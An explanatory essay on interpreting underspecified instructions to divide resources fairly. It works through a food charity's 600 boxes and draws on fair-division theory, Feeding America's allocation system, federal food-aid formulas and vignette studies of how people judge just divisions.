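# Instructions to divide fairly that do not say what or among whom: asking, defaults and allocations that suit several readings

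## What an instruction to divide fairly leaves open

Fair division is the problem of sharing a limited supply among parties who each have a claim to it. Much of the theory starts from a known quantity and a known list of claimants. Moulin's economics chapter *Fair Distribution*, for example, takes as given an amount of one commodity, a set of people and the size of each person's claim. In ordinary life, people who ask for a fair division seldom give all of this information. When a board tells its staff to distribute donations fairly, or a manager asks an AI system to spread the night shifts equally, somebody has to decide what "fairly" or "equally" means in numbers.

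The instruction-giver is the person or body that gives an instruction to divide fairly. The specifier is the person or AI system that turns it into a rule someone can carry out. This is difficult because several rules fit the same short instruction, and they differ in who gets how much.

### Six hundred boxes

Suppose a dispatcher at a food charity has 600 boxes of food and a written instruction from her manager to share them equally among A, B and C, three local organisations that hand out food. A serves 50 clients, 40 of them poor, and has no boxes in stock. B serves 100 clients, 50 of them poor, and has 50 boxes. C serves 150 clients, 30 of them poor, and has 250 boxes left from earlier deliveries.

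The simplest division of the 600 boxes gives each of the three organisations 200 (R1). But the dispatcher may suspect that her manager was thinking of the clients, since they are the ones who eat the food. There are 300 clients, so each would get two boxes, which makes 100 for A, 200 for B and 300 for C (R2). If the charity exists to feed poor people, she might count only the 120 poor clients, at five boxes each. Then A gets 200, B 250 and C 150 (R3). She could also count the 300 boxes the organisations already hold. After the delivery there will be 900 boxes for 300 clients, or three each, so A should end up with 150, B with 300 and C with 450. Subtracting what each organisation already has gives deliveries of 150, 250 and 200 (R4).

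| Reading | Currency | Unit of distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | boxes delivered | organisations | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| R2 | boxes delivered | clients | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| R3 | boxes delivered | poor clients | 200 | 250 | 150 |
| R4 | boxes held after delivery | clients | 150 | 250 | 200 |

The currency is what is to be distributed fairly, such as money, meals, needs met or welfare. The unit of distribution is the kind of party whose shares one compares, such as persons, households or organisations. A reading is a complete interpretation of the instruction, which fixes a currency and a unit and therefore an allocation. R1 and R2 differ only in the unit, and R2 and R4 only in the currency. One could also describe R3 as equalising need met, with the number of poor people as a proxy for need. The boxes go to the same places under either description, so the choice of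 description matters little as long as the dispatcher knows what to count.

Each of these divisions is equal by its own measure and unequal by the others. Under R2 each client gets two boxes, but C receives ten boxes for every poor client it has and A receives two and a half. Under R1 there are four boxes for each client of A and one and a third for each client of C. The choice also matters more to A and C than to B. C gets 300 boxes under R2 and half that under R3, and A gets twice as many under R1 or R3 as under R2, while B gets either 200 or 250. The directors of A and C could each sincerely argue, in the name of equality, for the reading that favours their own organisation.

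The note names three organisations, but it may do so only because the van stops there, so it doesn't settle the unit. Moulin points out that unequal entitlements are common where the recipients are institutions or represent groups. For example, members of the European Union have unequal voting weights because their populations differ. That favours R2 over R1, at least by analogy, but a manager who wants the three organisations to feel that she treats them as equal partners could still have meant R1.

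Choosing a unit still leaves open who is included. In *Policy Paradox*, Stone imagines sharing a chocolate cake among the students in her class and then hearing from everyone who was not there, including students who would have enrolled had the catalogue mentioned cake. She describes their complaint as "equal slices but unequal invitations." The dispatcher could hear the same complaint from an organisation D missing from the note, or from people who would be clients of A if it opened in the evenings.

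If the manager had written "fairly" instead of "equally", the dispatcher would have even more to decide, because a fair division need not be equal by any measure. Moulin applies four principles to food rationing in a besieged town. Compensation for need would give more food to children and the sick. Reward would give more to those who risked their lives to bring the supplies in. Fitness, Moulin's term for sending resources where they do most good, would feed the town's defenders first. The fourth principle is that people have rights to food regardless of what they need or deserve, which would make rations either equal or dependent on social rank. Aristotle's maxim that equals should be treated equally, and unequals unequally in proportion to the relevant differences, is compatible with all four principles because it doesn't specify which differences are relevant.

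### What philosophers have proposed to equalise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2021) lists "equality of what?" and "equality among whom?" as separate controversies, which correspond to the currency and the unit. Philosophers have a long list of answers to the question about currency. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, set out several of them, and Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, reviewed the debate that followed. The main candidates are these:

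- **Welfare:** how much enjoyment people have, or how far they get what they prefer.
- **Resources:** what people have at their disposal. John Rawls's version is a list of "primary goods" such as liberties, income and wealth.
- **Opportunity:** Richard Arneson's equal opportunity for welfare permits unequal welfare where the difference comes from people's own choices. Cohen's "access to advantage" is a broader relative that takes in resources as well.
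- **Capability:** what a person is able to do, for example move about or meet their nutritional requirements. This is Sen's own proposal.

The argument between them relies largely on cases in which the choice of currency changes who has a claim to help. Sen describes a man with a physical disability and a jolly disposition. He is as happy as other people and has the same goods, so neither equal welfare nor equal primary goods gives him a claim to extra help. Anyone who thinks he has one must be counting something else, which Sen takes to be capability. Cohen adds a man who can move his arms well but suffers severe pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would stop. Since he is able to move his arms, the case for buying him the medicine rests on how he feels, and Cohen concludes that a pure resource view leaves something out. Sen called capability equality a partial guide, and Cohen said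 that his own proposal needed much further refinement, so a specifier cannot simply look up the right currency.

Cohen mentions three things one might measure when dividing food: a person's food supply, their level of nutrition and the utility they get from eating. Moulin separates the first two by writing *y* for the amount of food a person eats and *u*(*y*) for the level of nourishment it produces, from 0 for starvation to 1 for needs fully met. For the same *y*, a pregnant woman has a lower *u*(*y*) than an elderly man, so she needs more food to be as well nourished. Sen notes that body size has a similar effect. All four readings of the manager's note count boxes. If A's clients include many pregnant women, R2 leaves them less well nourished than C's clients even though everyone has two boxes. A manager who cared about nourishment would want a fifth reading.

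She might still settle for boxes, because a dispatcher can count them. Cohen discusses a related worry about welfare, that officials could equalise it only by prying into how happy everyone is. He classes this as a reason to limit the pursuit of equal welfare rather than a reason to think welfare is the wrong thing to equalise. The same distinction helps with complaints about an allocation. If A's director objects to R2 because C already has a full storeroom, she is proposing a different reading, R4. If the driver says that C has no refrigerator space left and the extra boxes will rot, he is pointing out a problem with carrying out R2, and he may still accept R2 as an account of what "equally" meant. A specifier who treats both as the same kind of objection will change the reading in response to the driver, when adding a second delivery date would have solved his problem.

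### How one charity chose

Feeding America, a US non-profit organisation, passes hundreds of millions of pounds of donated food a year on to about 210 regional food banks, and its staff have faced the dispatcher's problem in doing so. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017), by an economist who helped to redesign the system, reports that until 2005 food banks waited in a queue. Their place in it depended on how much food they had received relative to a measure of need, roughly the number of poor people in their area. The aim was to give each client the same number of pounds of food, which is close to R3 with pounds in place of boxes. The rule worked very well by its own measure, since a food bank with 1 per cent more measured need received 1.01 per cent more food.

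*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016) reports that food banks saw the rule as a sign of Feeding America's commitment to fairness, partly because the measures were transparent and staff seldom overrode them. But only about a quarter of food banks' food came through Feeding America, and the rule ignored the rest. Some food banks had generous local donors and others had almost none. The Idaho food bank was offered potatoes when it had a warehouse full of them. Something like R4 would have dealt with this, but Feeding America could not have used it because it had no data on what was in the warehouses. The rule also treated a pound of potato chips as equal to a pound of peanut butter.

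Since 2005 food banks have bid for truckloads with tokens, which Feeding America hands out in proportion to the same measure of need. This kept the unit but changed the currency from pounds of food to the power to choose food. In the auctions, by Prendergast's estimate, food banks would give up 116 pounds of fresh produce for one pound of pasta. Ten per cent more measured need now brought only 4.3 per cent more pounds, since larger food banks bought better food or left tokens unspent. In the journal version of the study, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2022) found that small food banks acquired 72 per cent more pounds per client than large ones, with little nutritional loss, and estimated the gain in the value of the food at 21 per cent. Measured in pounds, this is a serious inequality, but measured in tokens, it is equal treatment of food banks that wanted different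 things. The 21 per cent gain is a good reason to like the new system, but it is a gain in total value, so it doesn't show which of these measures of fairness is right.

### Unstated, absent and conflicting intent

Feeding America had a committee that met for over a year, while the dispatcher has only her manager's note. What she can learn about its meaning depends on what the manager was thinking when she wrote it.

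The manager may have had an intent that she did not state. For example, she may have had R2 in mind because the charity has always counted clients, and it did not occur to her that anyone would count anything else. The dispatcher's guess will then be right or wrong, and she can find out what the manager meant by checking last year's deliveries or telephoning.

The manager may also have had no particular reading in mind. She may have written "equally" because she wanted no favouritism, without thinking about storerooms or poverty. In that case, old emails will not reveal a reading. If the dispatcher telephones, she will get an answer, quite possibly a prompt and confident one, but the manager will be making up her mind during the call. The answer still carries authority because the decision is the manager's, but it is not evidence of what the note meant, and a differently worded question might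 have drawn a different answer.

The intent may also be conflicting, as when the note comes from a board whose members agreed on the word, but one meant R1 and another R3. Perhaps they could agree only on a vaguer word. Even if each member truthfully told the dispatcher what he or she meant, she would still not know how to load the van, because the board as a whole did not mean any single thing. She needs a way to settle the disagreement, or someone with the standing to settle it. Spelling out the readings helps, but it may not be enough. *What Is the General Welfare?*, a paper on how economists evaluate policy, argues that formal statements of the different interpretations of "equity", a word with vague and conflicting uses in public debate, should clarify the concept but may well leave the disagreement unresolved.

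Sometimes, though, the conflict is smaller than it looks. Many food bank directors disliked the idea of a market for donated food, and one told Prendergast that he was a socialist and did not believe in markets. As the talks went on, much of the resistance proved to be a fear that the details would favour large food banks over small ones. The committee could change the details, so it added sealed bids, credit for the smaller food banks and the option of bidding jointly for a truckload.

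More than one of the three situations can occur in a single instruction. The manager may be sure that she meant all clients, not organisations, but have no view about stock. She then had an intent about the unit that she didn't state, and no intent about the currency. One telephone call establishes which unit she meant, which rules out R1 and R3, but she must then choose between R2 and R4 for the first time.

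The dispatcher can't tell these cases apart from the note alone, because it contains the same word in each. If she mistakes absent intent for unstated intent, she will attribute to her manager a meaning the manager never had. If she mistakes conflicting intent for unstated intent, she will ask whichever board member answers the phone and report that person's answer as the board's.

A specifier in her position has three options. She can ask, by giving vignettes (short concrete cases with numbers) to the instruction-giver or, as a food-rescue project in Pittsburgh did, to the people with a stake in the result, and inferring the reading from how they would divide. She can adopt a default, a reading that applies whenever the instruction-giver has said nothing more specific, and write it down where others can see it and object. Or she can look for a robust allocation, one that leaves no organisation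 too far below what any reading on her list would grant it.

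## Listing the readings and testing whether the choice matters

The dispatcher needs a list of what the note could mean, whether she asks, adopts a default or looks for a robust allocation. She pairs every plausible currency with every plausible unit and strikes out the pairs that the circumstances rule out. She then works out the allocation under each remaining reading for a real case and measures how far apart the allocations are. If they hardly differ, she can load the van without settling which reading was meant.

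Listing the readings on paper helps because a specifier can easily choose one without noticing. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, tested four language models that turn questions into database queries. One question asked for the average rental price per day of a set of films. If one film costs $6 for two days and another $6 for six days, averaging the two daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average rental period gives $1.50. When a request left a choice like this open, the models returned both answers in only 15 to 58 per cent of the tests in which they could compute both. Xu and colleagues did much better with a method that first decides whether a request is open and then answers each interpretation separately. It raised the share of open requests that got every interpretation by 29 to 63 percentage points compared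 with giving a single answer, as commercial assistants do.

### From pairs to readings

Suppose the dispatcher considers three currencies and three units for the 600 boxes, which makes nine pairs. The table shows the deliveries to A, B and C for each pair that gives a definite allocation.

| Currency | Organisations | Clients | Poor clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes delivered | R1: 200, 200, 200 | R2: 100, 200, 300 | R3: 200, 250, 150 |
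| Boxes held after delivery | 300, 250, 50 | R4: 150, 250, 200 | 289, 311, 0 |
| Nourishment | no meaning | unknown | unknown |

An organisation can't be nourished, so that pair can be ruled out. The other two pairs in the bottom row make sense, but the manager is unlikely to have meant either. The note is about boxes, and she knows that nobody at the charity has the figures on what clients eat that either division would need.

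The dispatcher can exclude the two unnumbered pairs in the middle row for a different reason. Bringing every organisation up to the same stock would give C only 50 boxes. Bringing them up to the same stock per poor client would give C nothing, because it already holds more than its share. Suppose the charity has signed an agreement promising each partner at least 100 boxes in every delivery, and the manager knows about it. She probably did not intend a division that would break the agreement, which leaves R1 to R4.

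Sometimes the law rules out most readings of an instruction to divide fairly. The Emergency Food Assistance Program is a US federal scheme that supplies food to the states for people in need. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 251.3 Definitions* (2020), each state's share depends 60 per cent on its number of people in households below the poverty level and 40 per cent on its number of unemployed people. This rules out giving every state, or every resident, the same amount. The rule also requires the Department of Agriculture to divide surplus food by weight and the food it buys by dollar value. Under the Texas Administrative Code's *Allocation and Distribution*, the state uses the same 60/40 formula with county figures, but it may choose another method, such as going by the number of meals or households served, so a Texas official who has to divide the food "fairly" still has several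 readings to choose from.

Past practice is harder to use, as a dispute about voting districts shows. The US Supreme Court's principle of "one person, one vote" requires districts of roughly equal size, but size can be measured by residents or by eligible voters. Texas had adopted a state senate map whose districts differed by at most 8.04 per cent in total population but by more than 40 per cent in eligible voters. Two voters sued, arguing that the state had to equalise the number of eligible voters. In *Evenwel v. Abbott*, Ginsburg (2016), writing for the Court, rejected their claim on the basis of constitutional history, earlier decisions and settled practice. The earlier opinions contained sentences that supported either side, so Ginsburg also looked at how the Court had checked whether maps were equal enough, and found that it had consistently used total population. The dispatcher can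 likewise find out which figures her manager looked at when reviewing earlier deliveries.

The two voters replied that in the 1960s the two ways of counting seldom gave results different enough to raise the issue. Ginsburg did not accept this, partly because the Court had acknowledged in 1973 that voters might be unevenly spread. But in general, past practice does help to choose between readings only if they would have led to different results at the time. If A, B and C were much alike last year, the fact that each got 200 boxes is no evidence for R1 over R2.

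Showing that one reading is acceptable also does not rule out the others. The Court held that states may count residents and expressly left open whether they may count voters instead. If the dispatcher finds an old email in which the manager calls R1 fair, she has a reason to think R1 is more likely, but she should keep R2 on the list unless something in the email excludes it.

### The shortfall

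To measure how far two readings differ, suppose the dispatcher acts on one and the manager meant the other. The shortfall is the largest fraction by which any party falls below what the intended reading grants it. If party *i* gets *x*ᵢ and the intended reading grants it *y*ᵢ, then

shortfall = 1 − the smallest value of *x*ᵢ / *y*ᵢ.

Parties to whom the reading grants nothing drop out of the calculation. If the dispatcher delivers 200 boxes to each organisation and the manager meant R2, the ratios are 200/100 for A, 200/200 for B and 200/300 for C. The smallest is two thirds, so the shortfall is 0.33. The other cells follow in the same way:

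| Acted on | R1 meant | R2 meant | R3 meant | R4 meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| R2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| R3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| R4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 |

The table is not symmetrical. Confusing R1 with R2 moves 100 boxes between A and C either way, but 100 boxes are a third of the 300 that R2 grants C and half of the 200 that R1 grants A. To keep the columns on one scale, all the ratios compare deliveries, even for R4, which measures shares by the stock held afterwards. If the dispatcher compared stocks, acting on R1 when R4 was meant would leave B with 250 boxes instead of 300, a shortfall of 0.17.

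*On Fairness and Efficiency in Nonprofit Operations* (2024), a study of how charities can divide supplies among communities they serve one after another, similarly measures unfairness by the expected maximum shortfall in any community, relative to its demand. This protects a small party whose loss would disappear in an average, but it leaves out everyone except the party that does worst and takes no account of how many boxes or people are involved. Acting on R2 when R1 was meant leaves A 100 boxes short, and acting on R3 when R2 was meant leaves C 150 short, yet the measure is 0.50 in both cases. It is therefore sensible to keep the numbers of boxes next to the table.

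The choice of reading can also make no difference. Suppose A, B and C each had 100 clients, 40 of them poor, and 100 boxes in stock. R1 gives each organisation 200 boxes. R2 gives two boxes to each of the 300 clients, and R3 gives five to each of the 120 poor clients, so both also give each organisation 200. Under R4 there are 900 boxes for 300 clients, including those in stock, so each organisation should end up with 300 and needs 200 more. Every cell of the shortfall table is therefore 0. The dispatcher has no reason to telephone anyone about this delivery, but she should keep the list because the figures may be different next month.

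Exact agreement is rare, so she needs to know roughly how small a difference she can ignore. US courts presume that a state legislative map is acceptable if its largest and smallest districts differ by less than 10 per cent. She might similarly decide not to telephone about a shortfall under 0.05.

She should run the test on all the parties, since the readings may agree for some and diverge widely for others. The federal food programme's *TEFAP Allocation Worksheet #1* divides $80 million of administrative funds for the 2026 fiscal year. Kansas has 0.825 per cent of both the country's poor and its unemployed, so it would get about $660,000 under either count, and an official who tested only Kansas would see no difference between the readings. Puerto Rico has 2.74 per cent of the poor but only 0.94 per cent of the unemployed, so it would get $2.19 million if the government counted only poor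 people and about $750,000 if it counted only unemployed people. If the law meant poverty and the government used unemployment, Puerto Rico would get 66 per cent less than it was due.

### Putting weights on the readings

The shortfall table shows how bad each mistake would be, but not how likely it is. The dispatcher can estimate the likelihood by giving each reading a rough weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose she chooses 0.4 for R1, 0.3 for R2, 0.2 for R3 and 0.1 for R4.

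She could partly defend these numbers. R1 comes first because the note names three organisations and mentions nobody else. R2 comes next because the charity's annual reports count clients. R3 fits the charity's purpose, but a manager who wanted to favour poor clients would probably have mentioned them. R4 comes last because the manager has never asked for the stock figures. A record of similar notes whose meaning later became clear would be a better basis. If four out of ten had meant equal amounts per organisation, the 0.4 would rest on evidence rather than an impression.

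The meaning of the weights depends on whether the manager had a reading in mind. If she intended one but didn't state it, 0.4 is the probability that she meant R1. If she didn't, there was no intended reading to identify, and 0.4 can only be the probability that she would choose R1 when asked. For a divided board, 0.4 might be the share of members who favour R1.

One small fact can change the order of weights like these. Suppose the dispatcher learns that the note names organisations only because the van stops there. If she halves the weight on R1 and rescales all four weights to add up to 1, they become 0.25, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125, and R2 is now the most likely reading. She should therefore try several sets of weights that she finds believable, and be wary of any decision that holds under only one of them.

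Asking a language model for the weights doesn't remove the problem. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) examined whether such models can tell courts what words ordinarily mean. Some models' answers agreed with human judgment, but only for some phrasings of the question, and the probabilities behind the answers were no more reliable. A model's weight of 0.4 may depend partly on how the dispatcher phrased her request.

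### How the list goes wrong

A common mistake is to choose a currency because the database records it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish a construct, such as a patient's need for care, from its operationalisation, the quantity used to measure it. One of their examples is the scoring systems that US health systems use to choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. The programmes are meant for the patients with the greatest care needs, but many of the scoring systems predict who will have the highest costs, which insurance records make easy to count.

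Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such system in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, because Black patients had less access to care. At the score that automatically identified a patient for the programme, Black patients had on average 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers then in effect ran the dispatcher's test with three currencies, training a new predictor for each on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the predictor ranked people by total costs, 21.0 per cent when it used the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 per cent when it used active chronic conditions. The predictors otherwise performed similarly, so a check of overall accuracy would have missed the difference.

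Counting cost can be legitimate. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money was part of the programme's purpose, and someone who would rather count illness than serve that purpose disagrees about values. But if the purpose is to help the sickest, the programme should count illness, which cost measures poorly. Jacobs and Wallach ask designers to state which understanding they are measuring, because the people affected find it harder to join a dispute about values when it is hidden in the mathematics.

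Schwartz and Caspi (2023), in *The charitable food system as a change agent*, report that food banks used to measure success in pounds distributed, and so put quantity ahead of nutritional quality. *Nutrition standards for the charitable food system* adds that healthier food often costs more per pound, so a food bank with a fixed budget can look worse in its own reports for buying it. The dispatcher also risks putting quantity ahead of nutritional quality by counting boxes.

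A database can also determine what counts as one unit. If A records visits, someone who comes twice a week may appear as two clients. Xu and colleagues mention an influential study of public debt and economic growth that averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries, so a country with one year of high debt counted as much as a country with many. The study reported growth of −0.1 per cent a year in high-debt countries. With corrected data and every year counted equally, the figure was 2.2 per cent.

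The dispatcher may also leave out a reading that affected people hold. Language models are prone to this. *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) reports that a model asked for all the interpretations of a request typically lists only some, usually the most straightforward. People miss readings too. Many food pantries used to hand every client the same pre-packed bag, sometimes adjusted for family size. Schwartz and Caspi note that this guaranteed equal treatment but left clients unable to refuse food they did not want or could not eat. Someone who can't eat half the bag may think a fair share means an equal amount of usable food. A list based on delivery records would not include that reading, so the dispatcher should show her list to the directors of A, B and C, and to some clients, before she relies on it.

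The opposite mistake is to pad the list with readings nobody holds. The dispatcher could calculate an exact allocation from boxes per volunteer or per square metre of storeroom, but including an absurd reading can pull a compromise towards it. Even harmless variants of a listed reading distort the weights. If she has no idea which of R1 to R4 is right and weights them equally, R3 gets 0.25. If she then adds "poor adults" and "poor households" as separate readings and weights all six equally, the three that count poverty get 0.5 in total, although she has learned nothing more about what her manager meant.

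Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, dealt with both mistakes when they trained language models to list interpretations. They rewarded the models for covering the valid answers when a request was ambiguous, and for not inventing alternatives when it was clear. The dispatcher can test each reading by asking who would defend it. For R4 she can name A's director, who has already complained about C's full storeroom. If she can't think of anyone who would argue for boxes per volunteer, she should leave it out.

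## Asking what was meant through concrete cases

The dispatcher could phone her manager and ask which currency and unit the manager had in mind. Few managers have thought about their instructions in those terms. During the call, this one would have to learn what a currency is, work out what each candidate means for A, B and C, and decide whether she likes the result. If she says "need, I suppose", the dispatcher still doesn't know whether to count poor clients, as R3 does, or to allow for full storerooms, as R4 does.

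People can also be wrong about their own rules. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues asked participants to describe which email addresses a program should accept. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted an address ending in .edu.

Schokkaert, Devooght and colleagues (2007), in *Allocating an indivisible good*, told first-year university students in Belgium, Burkina Faso and Indonesia about three farmers who receive a free plough that only one of them can use. John could grow an extra 120 kg with it, Peter 60 kg and Mark 30 kg. Nearly all the students gave John the plough, and then chose a fair division of his extra 120 kg from a list of eight. In Belgium, 78 per cent chose a division under which no farmer would want to swap places with another. But only 36.2 per cent of the Belgians called that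 rule just when the questionnaire put it into words.

Part of this gap can be explained without assuming that the students contradicted themselves. Half of the 78 per cent had given each farmer 40 kg. Equal shares leave no one with a reason for envy, but a student can like them without caring about envy. The verbal question also described a harvest to which everyone had contributed, unlike the one in the plough story. Still, the manager's agreement to a rule over the telephone gives the dispatcher only weak evidence of how she would load the van, and a single division she makes is also weak evidence of her rule.

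A vignette lets the manager answer with numbers of boxes. The dispatcher describes two organisations, gives the figures and asks how many boxes each should get. She picks figures for which the readings give different allocations, then works out which currency and unit the answer fits, so the manager doesn't have to.

### Grapefruit and avocados

The best-known vignettes of this kind are in Yaari and Bar-Hillel's *On Dividing Justly* (1984). Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, whose entrance examination ended with a question about dividing fruit. Each applicant got one question and had five minutes to choose from a list of divisions or propose a different one, which hardly any did.

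The question was how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith, who could not trade afterwards. In one version the two men differ in their needs. Doctors have found that Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of "vitamin F" from a grapefruit and none from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either fruit, and both men want the fruit only for the vitamin. In a second version they differ in their tastes. Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. In a third they differ only in their beliefs. Jones thinks a grapefruit contains 100 milligrams and an avocado none, Smith thinks each contains 50, and nobody knows the truth.

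The numbers 100, 0 and 50 are the same in all three versions, but the answers were very different. The last three columns show the percentage of respondents who chose each division.

| Jones gets | Smith gets | Vitamin F in the needs version (Jones, Smith) | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122 people) | Beliefs (145 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600, 600 | 8 | 9 | 34 |
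| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600, 900 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800, 800 | 82 | 28 | 51 |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900, 750 | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200, 600 | 2 | 35 | 7 |

When the men differed in need, 82 per cent chose the division that gives each man 800 milligrams. When they differed in taste, only 28 per cent did, and the most popular choice was to give Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, which maximizes the total value of the fruit.

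The needs version is an imperfect test of currency because splitting the fruit equally also gives both men the same amount of vitamin, 600 milligrams each. Respondents may have rejected that division only because it wastes avocados on Jones. Another version separates the two currencies by lowering Smith's yield to 20 milligrams per fruit, so an equal split of the fruit gives Jones 600 milligrams and Smith 240. Equalizing the vitamin requires giving Jones 4 grapefruit and Smith everything else, and again 82 per cent chose that division.

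The same change had a different effect when the case concerned tastes. When Smith would pay only $0.20 a pound, the share of respondents who gave Jones all the grapefruit rose from 35 to 47 per cent, and the share who equalised the value of what the two men received fell from 28 to 6 per cent. But the share who gave Jones at least 8 grapefruit also fell, from 87 to 75 per cent.

Respondents were more evenly divided over beliefs. A third ignored them and split the fruit equally, while half equalised the amount of vitamin each man thought he was getting. In a related vignette, an estate is worth $1,000, but one heir is convinced it is worth $1,200 and the other that it is worth $800. Of 62 respondents, 52 per cent gave each heir $500 and 48 per cent gave $600 to the heir with the higher estimate.

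*Judgments of Distributive Justice* (Bar-Hillel, 1992), a sequel with Yaari published as a book chapter in 1993, reports the same pattern. Most people divide in proportion to need, and only a minority in proportion to beliefs. Someone who gets less out of each unit receives a larger share when the units meet a need and a smaller share when they give pleasure. The sequel also points out that real problems do not come labelled as needs or tastes. The dispatcher's cases are not labelled either. If A's clients want fresh vegetables, the manager may see this as a nutritional need or a preference, and her answer could depend on which.

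Even when every case is about needs, the details affect people's answers. In another vignette, Jones needs the vitamin in grapefruit but can use it only if he also gets some of the vitamin in avocados, while Smith needs only the vitamin in avocados. The possible health benefits for the two men are the same as in the first needs version, yet only 37 per cent of 110 respondents equalised them. Slightly more, 38 per cent, gave Jones all the grapefruit and split the avocados evenly. The list mistakenly omitted one of the five options, but only 8 per cent had chosen it in the original version, so the omission can hardly explain the whole difference. A dispatcher who wants to know how to divide boxes should therefore ask about a case with boxes that is close to her own.

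In these experiments, outsiders said what would be just, but the dispatcher wants to know what her manager meant and needs the manager's own answers. She could use the percentages at most to inform her starting weights, and they vary between groups. In the plough study, 39 per cent of the Belgian students divided the harvest equally, compared with 28 per cent in Burkina Faso and 15 per cent in Indonesia. Of the Indonesians, 56 per cent gave John more and the other two equal smaller shares. Schokkaert and colleagues warn against explaining these differences by nationality, since the Indonesian university recruits mainly Catholics of Chinese origin.

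### Two cases for four readings

She could ask her manager to divide the actual 600 boxes, since R1 to R4 each divide them differently. But A, B and C differ in clients, poverty and stock, and a busy manager might answer 180, 240 and 180, which fits none of the readings. The manager also knows the three directors and may be thinking about them. An easier question would use two invented organisations, P and Q. In each case below there are 200 boxes to deliver, and each cell under a reading gives P's boxes first.

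| Case | P | Q | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom and poverty | 100 clients, 60 poor, 10 boxes in stock | 100 clients, 40 poor, 50 boxes in stock | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 120, 80 | 120, 80 |
| Size | 50 clients, 25 poor, no stock | 150 clients, 75 poor, no stock | 100, 100 | 50, 150 | 50, 150 | 50, 150 |
| Poverty only | 100 clients, 60 poor, 30 boxes in stock | 100 clients, 40 poor, 30 boxes in stock | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 120, 80 | 100, 100 |

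The dispatcher first asks the manager about the storeroom-and-poverty case. If she gives P and Q 100 boxes each, she meant R1 or R2, and the dispatcher asks about the size case to find out which. If she gives P more, she meant R3 or R4, and the dispatcher asks about the poverty-only case, where P still gets more under R3 but not under R4. Two reliable answers are therefore enough to identify which of the four readings she meant.

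The organisations should be alike in everything the readings do not mention, most obviously effort. Schokkaert and Overlaet (1989), in *Moral Intuitions and Economic Models of Distributive Justice*, used similar vignettes about production and found that people regard differences in effort as the main justification for inequality. If the manager imagines that Q has 50 boxes because its staff spend their evenings ringing supermarkets, she may refuse to give it less, even though she would normally count stock. The dispatcher can prevent this by saying that both organisations' stock is left over from earlier deliveries.

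The dispatcher could also save her manager some arithmetic by printing the boxes per client for each option, as Yaari and Bar-Hillel printed the vitamins next to the fruit for every division on their list. However, the choice of which totals to print can sway the answer.

### When an answer may be wrong

A manager in a hurry may misread the stock figures or give a round number. Suppose the dispatcher thinks the manager's answers match the manager's intent 80 per cent of the time. She begins with the earlier weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 for R1 to R4 and asks about the storeroom-and-poverty case. The manager says P should get more.

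R3 and R4 predict this answer, so the dispatcher multiplies their weights by 0.8. R1 and R2 predict equal shares and could produce this answer only by mistake, so she multiplies theirs by 0.2. The results are 0.08, 0.06, 0.16 and 0.08, which add up to 0.38. Dividing each by that total gives the second row of this table. The last two rows show the weights after each possible answer to the poverty-only case.

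| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| "P should get more" | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Then "P should get more" again | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Or then "equal shares" | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

The first answer makes R3 the most likely reading, but its probability is still below one half. A second answer in favour of P would raise it to 0.74. If the manager says "equal shares" instead, which has a 55 per cent chance, R1 and R4 tie at 0.31 and the dispatcher knows little more than when she started.

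The figure of 80 per cent is a guess, which she can check by asking about the same case again a week later with the names of P and Q swapped. If each answer independently has an 80 per cent chance of being right, two answers to a question with two options will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A manager who remembers her first answer will agree with herself more often than that without being any more reliable. If the manager has misunderstood what "in stock" means, she'll make the same mistake both times.

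Inconsistent answers can also mean that the manager had no particular reading in mind. If the note came from a board, the dispatcher should put the cases to each member separately, because averaging their answers would make disagreement among them look like error.

### Choosing the next question

The more readings an instruction has, the harder it is to see which case to ask about next. Active learning studies how a computer program should choose its questions. Older methods pick examples from a fixed pool. In 2023 Li and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4, write the questions itself, a method they called generative active task elicitation. The model gave the user edge cases to judge, or asked yes-or-no or open-ended questions, and built on the user's earlier replies.

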